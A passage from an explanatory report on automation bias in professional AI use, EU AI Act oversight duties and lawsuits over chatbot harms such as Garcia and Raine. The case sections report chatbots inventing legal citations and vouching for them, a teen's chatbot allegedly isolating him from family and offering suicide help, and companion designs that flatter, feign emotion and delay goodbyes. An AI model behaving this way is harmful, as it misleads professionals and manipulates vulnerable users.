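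Time pressure seems to make errors larger rather than more frequent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tissue samples were above or below a 25% threshold for tumour cells. In 560 assessments with AI help, they switched sides because of its advice 67 times, 29 times correctly and 38 times wrongly. The wrong switches made up about 7% of all assessments. That share stayed about the same under time pressure, but the experts' estimates ended up further from the truth. This is only suggestive, because the researchers had too little data left for a proper statistical test. The 7% is also a share of all advice rather than of wrong advice, so it is not an over-reliance rate.

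Evidence on lawyers and officials consists mostly of individual cases. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) describes a Turkish enforcement office that preferred a model's rent calculation to undisputed documents. A German lawyer in the study by Beacock and colleagues used chatbots for translation at work, even though she found their wrong answers so believable that she struggled to recognise them. She worried that clients or colleagues might think her lazy.

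### Which interfaces make people check?

How advice is presented can matter at least as much as the experience of the person reading it. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either without AI or with GPT-4's advice in one of three formats (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*). The ranges in the table depend on whether the diagnosis and the explanation were each right.

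| What the radiologists saw | Right diagnoses they followed | Wrong diagnoses they followed | Accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% | +5.0 points (could be chance) |
| Five diagnoses in order of likelihood | 75–88% | 63–80% | +2.5 points (could be chance) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% | +12.2 points |

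The radiologists who saw the list of five diagnoses followed the AI's top choice more than twice as often when it was wrong. This format looks the most careful, since doctors learn to consider several diagnoses, but Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five seems complete, so readers stop looking for a diagnosis that isn't on it.

The accuracy of the advice also differed between formats. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, in 75% with the short answer, and in 65% with its top choice on the list. The step-by-step format kept its advantage after a statistical adjustment for this, but not in an analysis of only the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong. Each format produced four to seven wrong diagnoses, so a few unusual cases could have had a large effect. Some radiologists who gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 might have reached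 it without help.

Citations can help doctors judge an AI's advice, but they may also make wrong advice more convincing. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, when the AI gave a wrong answer and the doctor had the right one, doctors kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the AI's sources supported it, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a source did. Trusting a supported answer was usually sensible, because the AI was right 93% of the time when most doctors judged that a source backed it up, and 66% when they judged that none did. The study doesn't prove that the citations caused doctors to give up right answers, since a doctor who already found the wrong answer convincing may have read its sources more generously.

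A popular remedy is to make professionals commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. *From Tool to Teammate* compared this with showing the AI's opinion first, using a version of GPT customised for working with clinicians. Compared with conventional resources, scores rose by 9.9 percentage points when the AI went first and by 6.8 points when the clinician did. The difference between the two could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that answering first is better overall. The dermatology doctors all answered first, yet they abandoned more than a third of their correct answers when the AI wrongly disagreed.

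Answering before seeing the AI's advice might still reduce over-reliance without raising the average score. When most of the advice is good, seeing it early helps in most cases, which can hide any benefit of answering first in the few cases where the advice is bad. A hospital that records doctors' answers before and after they see the advice can also count how often they changed a right answer to a wrong one, which it can't do if they see the advice from the start.

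The most promising remedy is to tell people which answers to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in AI diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and half of the recommendations contained planted errors. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations, though the true benefit could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

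The traffic light resembles output filtering because other models check each answer, but it leaves the decision to the doctor. The result may be optimistic because researchers inserted the errors into otherwise sound recommendations, where another model could detect them. Models trained on similar data may naturally make the same mistakes, so three models could agree on a wrong diagnosis and give it a green light.

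### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act refers to automation bias and is, as far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. It applies only to AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including through suitable interface tools. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias.

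Deployers, the organisations that use a system in their work, have their own duties under Article 26. They must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. Employers must also tell workers before using such a system on them.

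Article 4, on AI literacy, is much wider, covering all providers and deployers, including organisations whose staff use ordinary chatbots. It originally required them to ensure "a sufficient level" of literacy as far as they could. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this with a duty to take measures that support its development, and states that nobody has to guarantee any particular level. Lawmakers made this change to reduce the burden on smaller companies.

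| Duty | Who has it | Which systems | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI literacy, Article 4 | Providers and deployers | All AI systems | Since February 2025, with new wording since July 2026 |
| Design for human oversight, Article 14 | Providers | High-risk only | December 2027 for listed uses, August 2028 for regulated products |
| Competent human overseers, Article 26 | Deployers | High-risk only | The same dates |

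The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules but did not change the wording of Article 14. They also require the Commission to specify by August 2027 where it will relax particular high-risk duties, possibly including human oversight, for products covered by other EU safety laws that offer equivalent protection.

Many chatbots that professionals use will never be subject to Article 14. The listed high-risk uses include screening job applicants, assessing people's credit and helping judges to research and apply the law. A legal research tool is therefore high-risk if its provider intends it to help judges in this way, but not if it is for solicitors. Software sold for medical diagnosis may be high-risk as a medical device, but a general-purpose chatbot that a doctor consults normally isn't. A company that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for screening job applicants can take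 on a provider's duties. Paul, Weiss notes that the Commission's guidelines on these boundaries were still in draft in July 2026.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that a design that encourages automation bias does not make a system high-risk under the Act. ChatGPT misled doctors in the Pakistani trial when researchers altered its advice, yet a doctor using it the same way in Europe would probably have only the literacy duty and her own professional obligations to guide her.

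Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that Article 14 should not put the duty on the provider alone. The provider must make awareness of automation bias possible, but the bias occurs in the deployer's workplace. If a hospital gives its radiologists two minutes per scan, a warning on the screen won't give them more time to check. They add that automation bias is hard to prove in a particular case because the right decision may not be known. They want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on automation bias, and they want both providers and deployers to be accountable for the bias.

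The trials support them on awareness. The doctors in Pakistan had studied the weaknesses of AI and still over-relied on it. A regulator could make Article 14 more useful by using its requirement of effective oversight to ask providers for test results. A provider would show experts its system's right and wrong answers in the intended format, then report how many of each they accepted. There is still time to put this test into the standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by then.

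The literacy duty is even weaker, though it has some force. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, warns in *AI literacy* that a lack of literacy can count as a breach of an organisation's duty of care, especially if someone comes to harm. It therefore advises organisations to document their training. That gives them a reason to hold courses and record attendance, but not to check whether people make better decisions afterwards.

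### Does responsibility change behaviour?

Professional discipline doesn't depend on whether a system is high-risk. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawyer used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered yes. In June 2023 the judge fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000. By November 2025 a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 court cases worldwide involving material invented by AI. Many came from people representing themselves, who aren't subject to professional discipline.

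Guidance for both lawyers and doctors puts the duty on the individual. The American Bar Association's 2024 opinion on generative AI tells lawyers to check the technology's output as closely as the tool and the task require. The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license American doctors, advised that year that doctors remain responsible when they use AI and should be able to explain why they followed its recommendation.

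Some evidence suggests that responsibility makes people more careful. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had participants do flight-simulation tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Participants who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both commission and omission. The trials with doctors may therefore overstate over-reliance, because the patients were fictional and the doctors could not be sued for their mistakes.

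But the lawyers in Charlotin's database were already answerable to their courts, and many filed their papers long after *Mata* became famous. This doesn't prove that sanctions fail, because far more lawyers use AI now than in 2023, and the share of them who file invented cases may have fallen even as the number rose. To find out, someone would have to check a random sample of court filings from each year.

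Courts can fairly sanction a lawyer for submitting invented citations, because she can look up 20 cases in perhaps an hour. Output filtering could also largely solve this problem. A legal research product can compare every citation with a database of real decisions and block the invented ones, without relying on the lawyer's attention. A chatbot's misdescription of a real decision is much harder to catch, because someone has to read the decision.

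A plausible but wrong diagnosis is even harder to catch. The doctor may have to work through the whole case herself to detect it, and a hospital that bought the system to see more patients won't give her time for that. If the display also makes her more likely to agree, holding her responsible mostly just assigns blame. It may even increase over-reliance if she expects more trouble for wrongly overruling the system than for wrongly following it. Professional bodies could reduce that risk by asking doctors for their reasons in both cases.

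A hospital could test its safeguards by mixing old cases with known outcomes into a training session and attaching wrong AI advice to some of them. Suppose its doctors accept 35 of 50 wrong suggestions with the current display and 15 of 50 with another. At the rates in the worked example, changing the display would prevent about 32 errors per 1,000 cases without new warnings or disciplinary hearings.

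## Who is answerable for harmful influence, and how can it be proved?

A family who believe that a chatbot led their son to suicide can't check what he would have done without it, whereas a hospital can count its doctors' wrong decisions in old cases because it knows the right diagnoses. American courts have begun to let such families sue over how companies design chatbots, but the first major case ended in a settlement and the largest group of cases is still at an early stage. Regulators have mostly acted against false safety claims and misuse of data, which are easier to prove than harmful influence.

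### Routes to liability

Someone who sues for negligence must show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. Under strict product liability, the claimant must show that a product's defective design or lack of a necessary warning caused the injury, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. One test of a defect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary customer would expect. California courts have an alternative test that helps claimants more. Once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

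| Route | What the claimant must show | Main difficulty with influence |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Carelessness that caused harm | Whether more care would have changed the outcome |
| Strict product liability | A defect that caused harm | Whether a chatbot is a product, and what it caused |
| Consumer law | Deceptive or unfair business conduct | It covers marketing better than conversations |
| California's SB 243 | An injury resulting from a breach of the companion chatbot law | Linking the injury to a missing notice or protocol |

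Under SB 243, an injured person can seek an injunction, legal fees and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The fixed sum helps people whose losses are hard to price. But an adult who becomes dependent on a companion chatbot has no claim under the law if the company followed the law's rules on notices and crisis response.

A breach of SB 243 might also support a negligence claim, because courts can presume carelessness when a company breaks a law meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Four of the eight ChatGPT lawsuits summarised in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) make this type of argument. Since January 2026, California has also barred companies from arguing in their defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

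### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with a Character.AI chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October, alleging that they had recklessly released chatbots that abused him sexually and emotionally. In written testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) also criticised design features such as a memory that builds up "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

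In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in its conversations. The claims against Google also survived, according to Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment site. Futurism reports that she dismissed a claim for emotional distress.

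Her distinction is easy to apply to an age check, which works the same way whatever the chatbot writes, but much harder to apply to a character that declares its love, because the declaration is an expression and the tendency to make it is a design choice. A trial might have clarified this, but in January 2026 the parties agreed to settle. The court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) reports that the companies also agreed to settle suits in Colorado, New York and Texas, and that the court documents did not disclose the terms.

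Conway's ruling therefore encourages other claimants but doesn't bind other judges. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman warned that early wins like this one might give false hope about how such lawsuits end. False hope now looks a little less likely because verdicts in New Mexico and California in March 2026 held social media companies liable for harm to minors (Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026)).

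### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and died by suicide the following April. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for negligence, strict product liability, unfair business practices and wrongful death.

Some allegations in the *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, concern content that a filter should have blocked. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT gave him technical information about suicide methods and offered to draft a suicide note. Other allegations concern influence. When he said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT allegedly told him that his brother had met only the version of him he let people see, while it had seen everything and was still his friend. The complaint attributes this influence to ChatGPT's memory, human-like manner,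 flattery, pressure to keep talking and constant availability.

The family also blame two changes in OpenAI's rules. The first ChatGPT refused to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the model to give users who raised the subject space "to feel heard and understood" and not to end the conversation. In February 2025 it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead. The family treat this weakening of an output rule as a design defect. The argument is promising because the company's own documents can prove the change. But the old rule may not have been safer, since a teenager who gets a flat refusal may not tell anyone else.

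OpenAI denied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had caused the teenager's death. It argued that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had told it he had had suicidal thoughts years before he began using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Kang's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI also blamed his misuse of the product.

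In February 2026 a judge coordinated *Raine* with other ChatGPT cases in San Francisco and paused them until a trial judge took over (MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026)). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, overseen by Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The parties still disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service outside strict product liability. If OpenAI wins that argument, the families could still sue for negligence but would have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

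The "service" label fits a lawyer who adapts her work to each client better than it fits a model that a company trains once and supplies to millions. Conway's approach in *Garcia* would at least let a court treat memory settings and missing age checks as part of a product's design without deciding whether every reply is a product.

Other lawsuits test how far responsibility extends. A federal case over a man who killed his mother and himself is proceeding alongside the state cases (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). In a case about a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the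 medication that kept her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Causation may be simpler to prove in that case, because lawyers can compare the schedule with the doses she took.

### Are a chatbot's replies protected speech?

Character Technologies argued that the US First Amendment's protection of free speech covered its chatbots' words even if they had led to a suicide. Judge Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. But she held that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. That could become a strong defence, since readers may have an interest in a text regardless of who or what wrote it.

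The free-speech group FIRE asked for an immediate appeal. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) called Conway's approach too narrow and objected to her reliance on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett. Barrett had questioned whether the First Amendment protects a platform's content choices once people have left those choices to AI. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* adds that courts have for decades rejected similar claims against other media on First Amendment grounds. The settlement left the dispute unresolved.

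Courts could also strike down the new state laws on free speech grounds. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (August 2026), a report from the Virginia legislature's technology commission, said it was too early to tell whether anyone would sue on this basis. New York's list of features banned for children seems the most vulnerable to such a challenge, because it mainly restricts what a chatbot may write. When the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children in 2011, it objected that the state's studies showed correlation, not causation. New York would have trouble proving causation, because the trials of warm chatbots did not include children.

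Rules about how a chatbot works have a better chance of surviving in court than rules about what it says. According to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*, a federal judge has refused to block California's limits on algorithmic feeds for children, rejecting the argument that algorithms predicting what children will find interesting are protected speech. A limit on a chatbot's memory, or on training it to prolong conversations, resembles that law more closely than a ban on phrases like "I missed you" does.

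### What regulators have done

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they tested companion chatbots for safety, limited children's use and informed parents of the risks. The agency can demand such reports without accusing a company of breaking the law, so the orders carried no penalty. Eleven months later, JCOTS reviewed chatbot investigations and lawsuits and listed no FTC case resulting from the inquiry.

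In the United States, the lawsuits by public authorities have come from the states. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026 over allegedly addictive design, and Pennsylvania sued it in May over a character called Emilie that presented itself as a doctor of psychiatry. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October.

Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. The states cite flattery and imitated emotion as evidence that the company was trying to build dependency. This approach sensibly avoids the hardest question of causation, because a state can show that a safety claim misled parents without showing what would have happened to a particular child. But unless the court also orders design changes, a company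 might respond by making fewer safety claims and leaving the product as it was.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, took another indirect route. It blocked Replika's use of Italian users' data in February 2023, partly because of the risks to children, and in 2025 it fined the app's maker, Luka, €5 million. It found that Luka had lacked a valid legal basis for using people's data, had explained that use badly and had not checked users' ages. None of these findings required proof that Replika had made anyone dependent. The fine gives companies a reason to handle what users tell them lawfully, but a company could do so and still sell a companion chatbot designed to plead with users when they try to leave.

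### Why one transcript is not enough

For a company to be liable for a death under California law, its chatbot must have been a substantial factor, but need not have been the only cause. A chatbot generally isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts don't by themselves defeat his parents' case, because a company can be liable for worsening a vulnerable person's condition. But those thoughts make it harder to know what he would have done without ChatGPT.

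Both sides can use the 100 referrals as evidence, since they show that ChatGPT often gave appropriate advice but also that it repeatedly responded to signs of danger while the conversations continued. According to the complaint, his use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 by April, after OpenAI relaxed its rules. The rule change could explain the rise, but so could worsening depression. It would help to know whether other distressed teenagers started using ChatGPT more in the same weeks, but only OpenAI has the records to check.

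The case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, lacks an obvious alternative explanation. His lawyers say he had no history of mental health problems and that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, to see life as suffering (Tech Justice Law (2026)). The lack of such a history makes the claim more plausible but doesn't prove it, since teenagers can hide distress from their families.

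Experts could replay a transcript on the same model with its memory switched off, or under the older rules, and generate each reply many times. This would show whether the memory or the newer rules made harmful replies more likely, but not what the user would have written back or whether he would have gone to his parents instead.

### Why an average is not enough either

A randomised experiment can estimate what a feature does to people on average, if it is large enough. Suppose auditors want to know whether a companion's pleas to stay raise users' scores on a 100-point scale of dependence. The scores have a standard deviation (σ) of 25, and the auditors want to detect a difference (δ) of 2 points. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. The number of people they need in each group is:

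n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ² = 2 × 7.84 × 625 / 4 = 2,450

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. The experiment needs about 4,900 people in total, and more if some drop out. Detecting a 1-point difference would take four times as many. Measuring everyone's dependence beforehand would greatly reduce the number needed. If people's earlier and later scores had a correlation of 0.8, about 880 people per group would be enough, instead of about 2,450.

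Severe harms are much harder to study because they are rare. If a psychiatric emergency normally affects 3 users in 10,000, auditors would need about 78,000 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting a doubling to 6. Few universities could run such an experiment, but a large chatbot company could run one as part of its ordinary product testing.

Even a perfect experiment would not identify which users were harmed. Suppose a feature raises the number of emergencies from 3 to 5 per 10,000 users and doesn't prevent any. Three of the five people would have had an emergency anyway, so without further information there is a 40% chance that the feature caused any particular emergency. A civil court normally requires causation to be more likely than not, so each of the five could lose, although the feature harmed two of them. Evidence from a person's own transcript could raise or lower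 that 40%, so a good case needs both experimental evidence and evidence from the transcript.

A revised EU directive on product liability eases the problem. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software and counts medically recognised psychological harm as damage. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume that a defect caused the harm if the claimant shows that it probably did. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

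### What auditors need and what they can get

| Evidence | What it could show | Who can usually get it |
|---|---|---|
| Full logs, including memory and system prompts | What the user saw and what the system knew | Users in part, courts and regulators by order |
| Records from safety classifiers | What the company's systems detected, and when | Courts and regulators by order |
| Saved model versions | Whether other settings would have produced safer replies | The company, or others by order |
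| Experiments on live products | The average effect of a feature | The company |

Companies change models often, so experts can't properly replay a user's conversation unless someone has saved the version the user talked to, along with its system prompt. Live experiments also matter, because simulated users can't become dependent. Companies already compare versions of their products on real users, so an auditor could ask them to measure dependence alongside session length and thumbs-up counts.

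Courts can order disclosure once someone has sued. Regulators have wider powers, such as those the FTC used, and the EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand documents about general-purpose models and evaluate the models. Independent researchers have much less access. The Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data, but only from platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, which excludes a companion app with a million users. JCOTS found that commercial chatbots lack independent, verifiable safety testing. Its proposals include reporting harmful incidents to Virginia's health agencies, which would reveal more cases but not what caused them.

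Access to chat logs can seriously harm privacy. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, claiming that her former boyfriend was certain to go back to ChatGPT to plan threats and violence. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before she sued. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the judge ordered OpenAI to give his chat logs to her lawyers within days. The danger she described may well have justified this, but he had recently left a mental health facility, and the logs could include anything he had confided to ChatGPT there or since. Removing names protects privacy only partly, because people also mention their employers, illnesses and children.

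Auditors studying average effects seldom need to read conversations. They can write the analysis, have it run on the company's computers under supervision, and take away only totals for each group. Users who agree could fill in questionnaires and share their logs. A lawsuit over one person's death does require a full transcript, but only of that person's conversations. Laws should also make companies keep old models and test results for several years, which intrudes on users' privacy much less than keeping every conversation.

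### Should providers owe users loyalty?

Lawyers, doctors and investment advisers often have a fiduciary duty to act in their clients' interests and not exploit their trust for personal gain. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, proposes a similar duty for companies whose chatbots present themselves as understanding advisers. Clients can't easily check an expert's advice, and the expert knows their secrets. Chatbot users are in much the same position, but a provider can currently favour an advertiser without telling them. Eom and colleagues found a related imbalance among users of AI companions, who had no control over the products but had to cope with the consequences when companies changed them.

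Under Erickson's proposal, a company that had taken money from payday lenders would have to disclose this when its chatbot gave advice on small-business loans. If the conflict of interest was serious enough, the chatbot would decline to advise. The company could not use private information against the user, and it could seek engagement only where this did not conflict with the user's interests. Erickson accepts that these rules might reduce engagement and satisfaction in the short run but expects them to build trust over time. This expectation may be too optimistic, because people in the flattery experiments trusted the chatbot that served them worse.

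Advertising creates a harder conflict of interest. In 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to an earlier proposal for online platforms, arguing that directors already owe duties to shareholders, who profit when users click on adverts and stay longer. A statute could give users priority, but a company that depended on adverts in chats would still face a conflict every time someone asked what to buy. Disclosure would be a weak remedy because users would see the same notice constantly. A strict duty of loyalty would probably require the company to keep sponsors from affecting advice at all.

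The most difficult objection is that people's wishes can conflict with their interests. A widow may want her companion chatbot to say every evening that it loves her, even though she has stopped answering her daughter's calls. A chatbot loyal to her interests might talk about the daughter instead, and the widow could reasonably feel that a company was managing her life. Erickson answers that a chatbot should advise without acting as a moral authority. It could explain vaping and its risks, but refuse to help with self-harm. How strict it should be would depend on how severe, likely and immediate the harm was, and whether it affected other people.

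A duty of loyalty to users is sensible but leaves much room for disagreement. Lawyers and doctors have an easier task because their clients come for a limited purpose and can refuse their advice. A general-purpose chatbot may help with a tax return, a divorce and a bad night's sleep within an hour, and no profession has worked out what loyalty requires in all of these.

The ban on self-dealing avoids most of this difficulty because a regulator can enforce it without deciding what is good for the user. An auditor could ask a chatbot the same thousand questions about loans, once with a sponsor and once without, and compare the recommendations. For companion chatbots, the auditor could check whether the company rewarded the model for delaying goodbyes. Fiduciary law also lets a court make a disloyal adviser give up the profits from a breach, even if the client can't show a loss.
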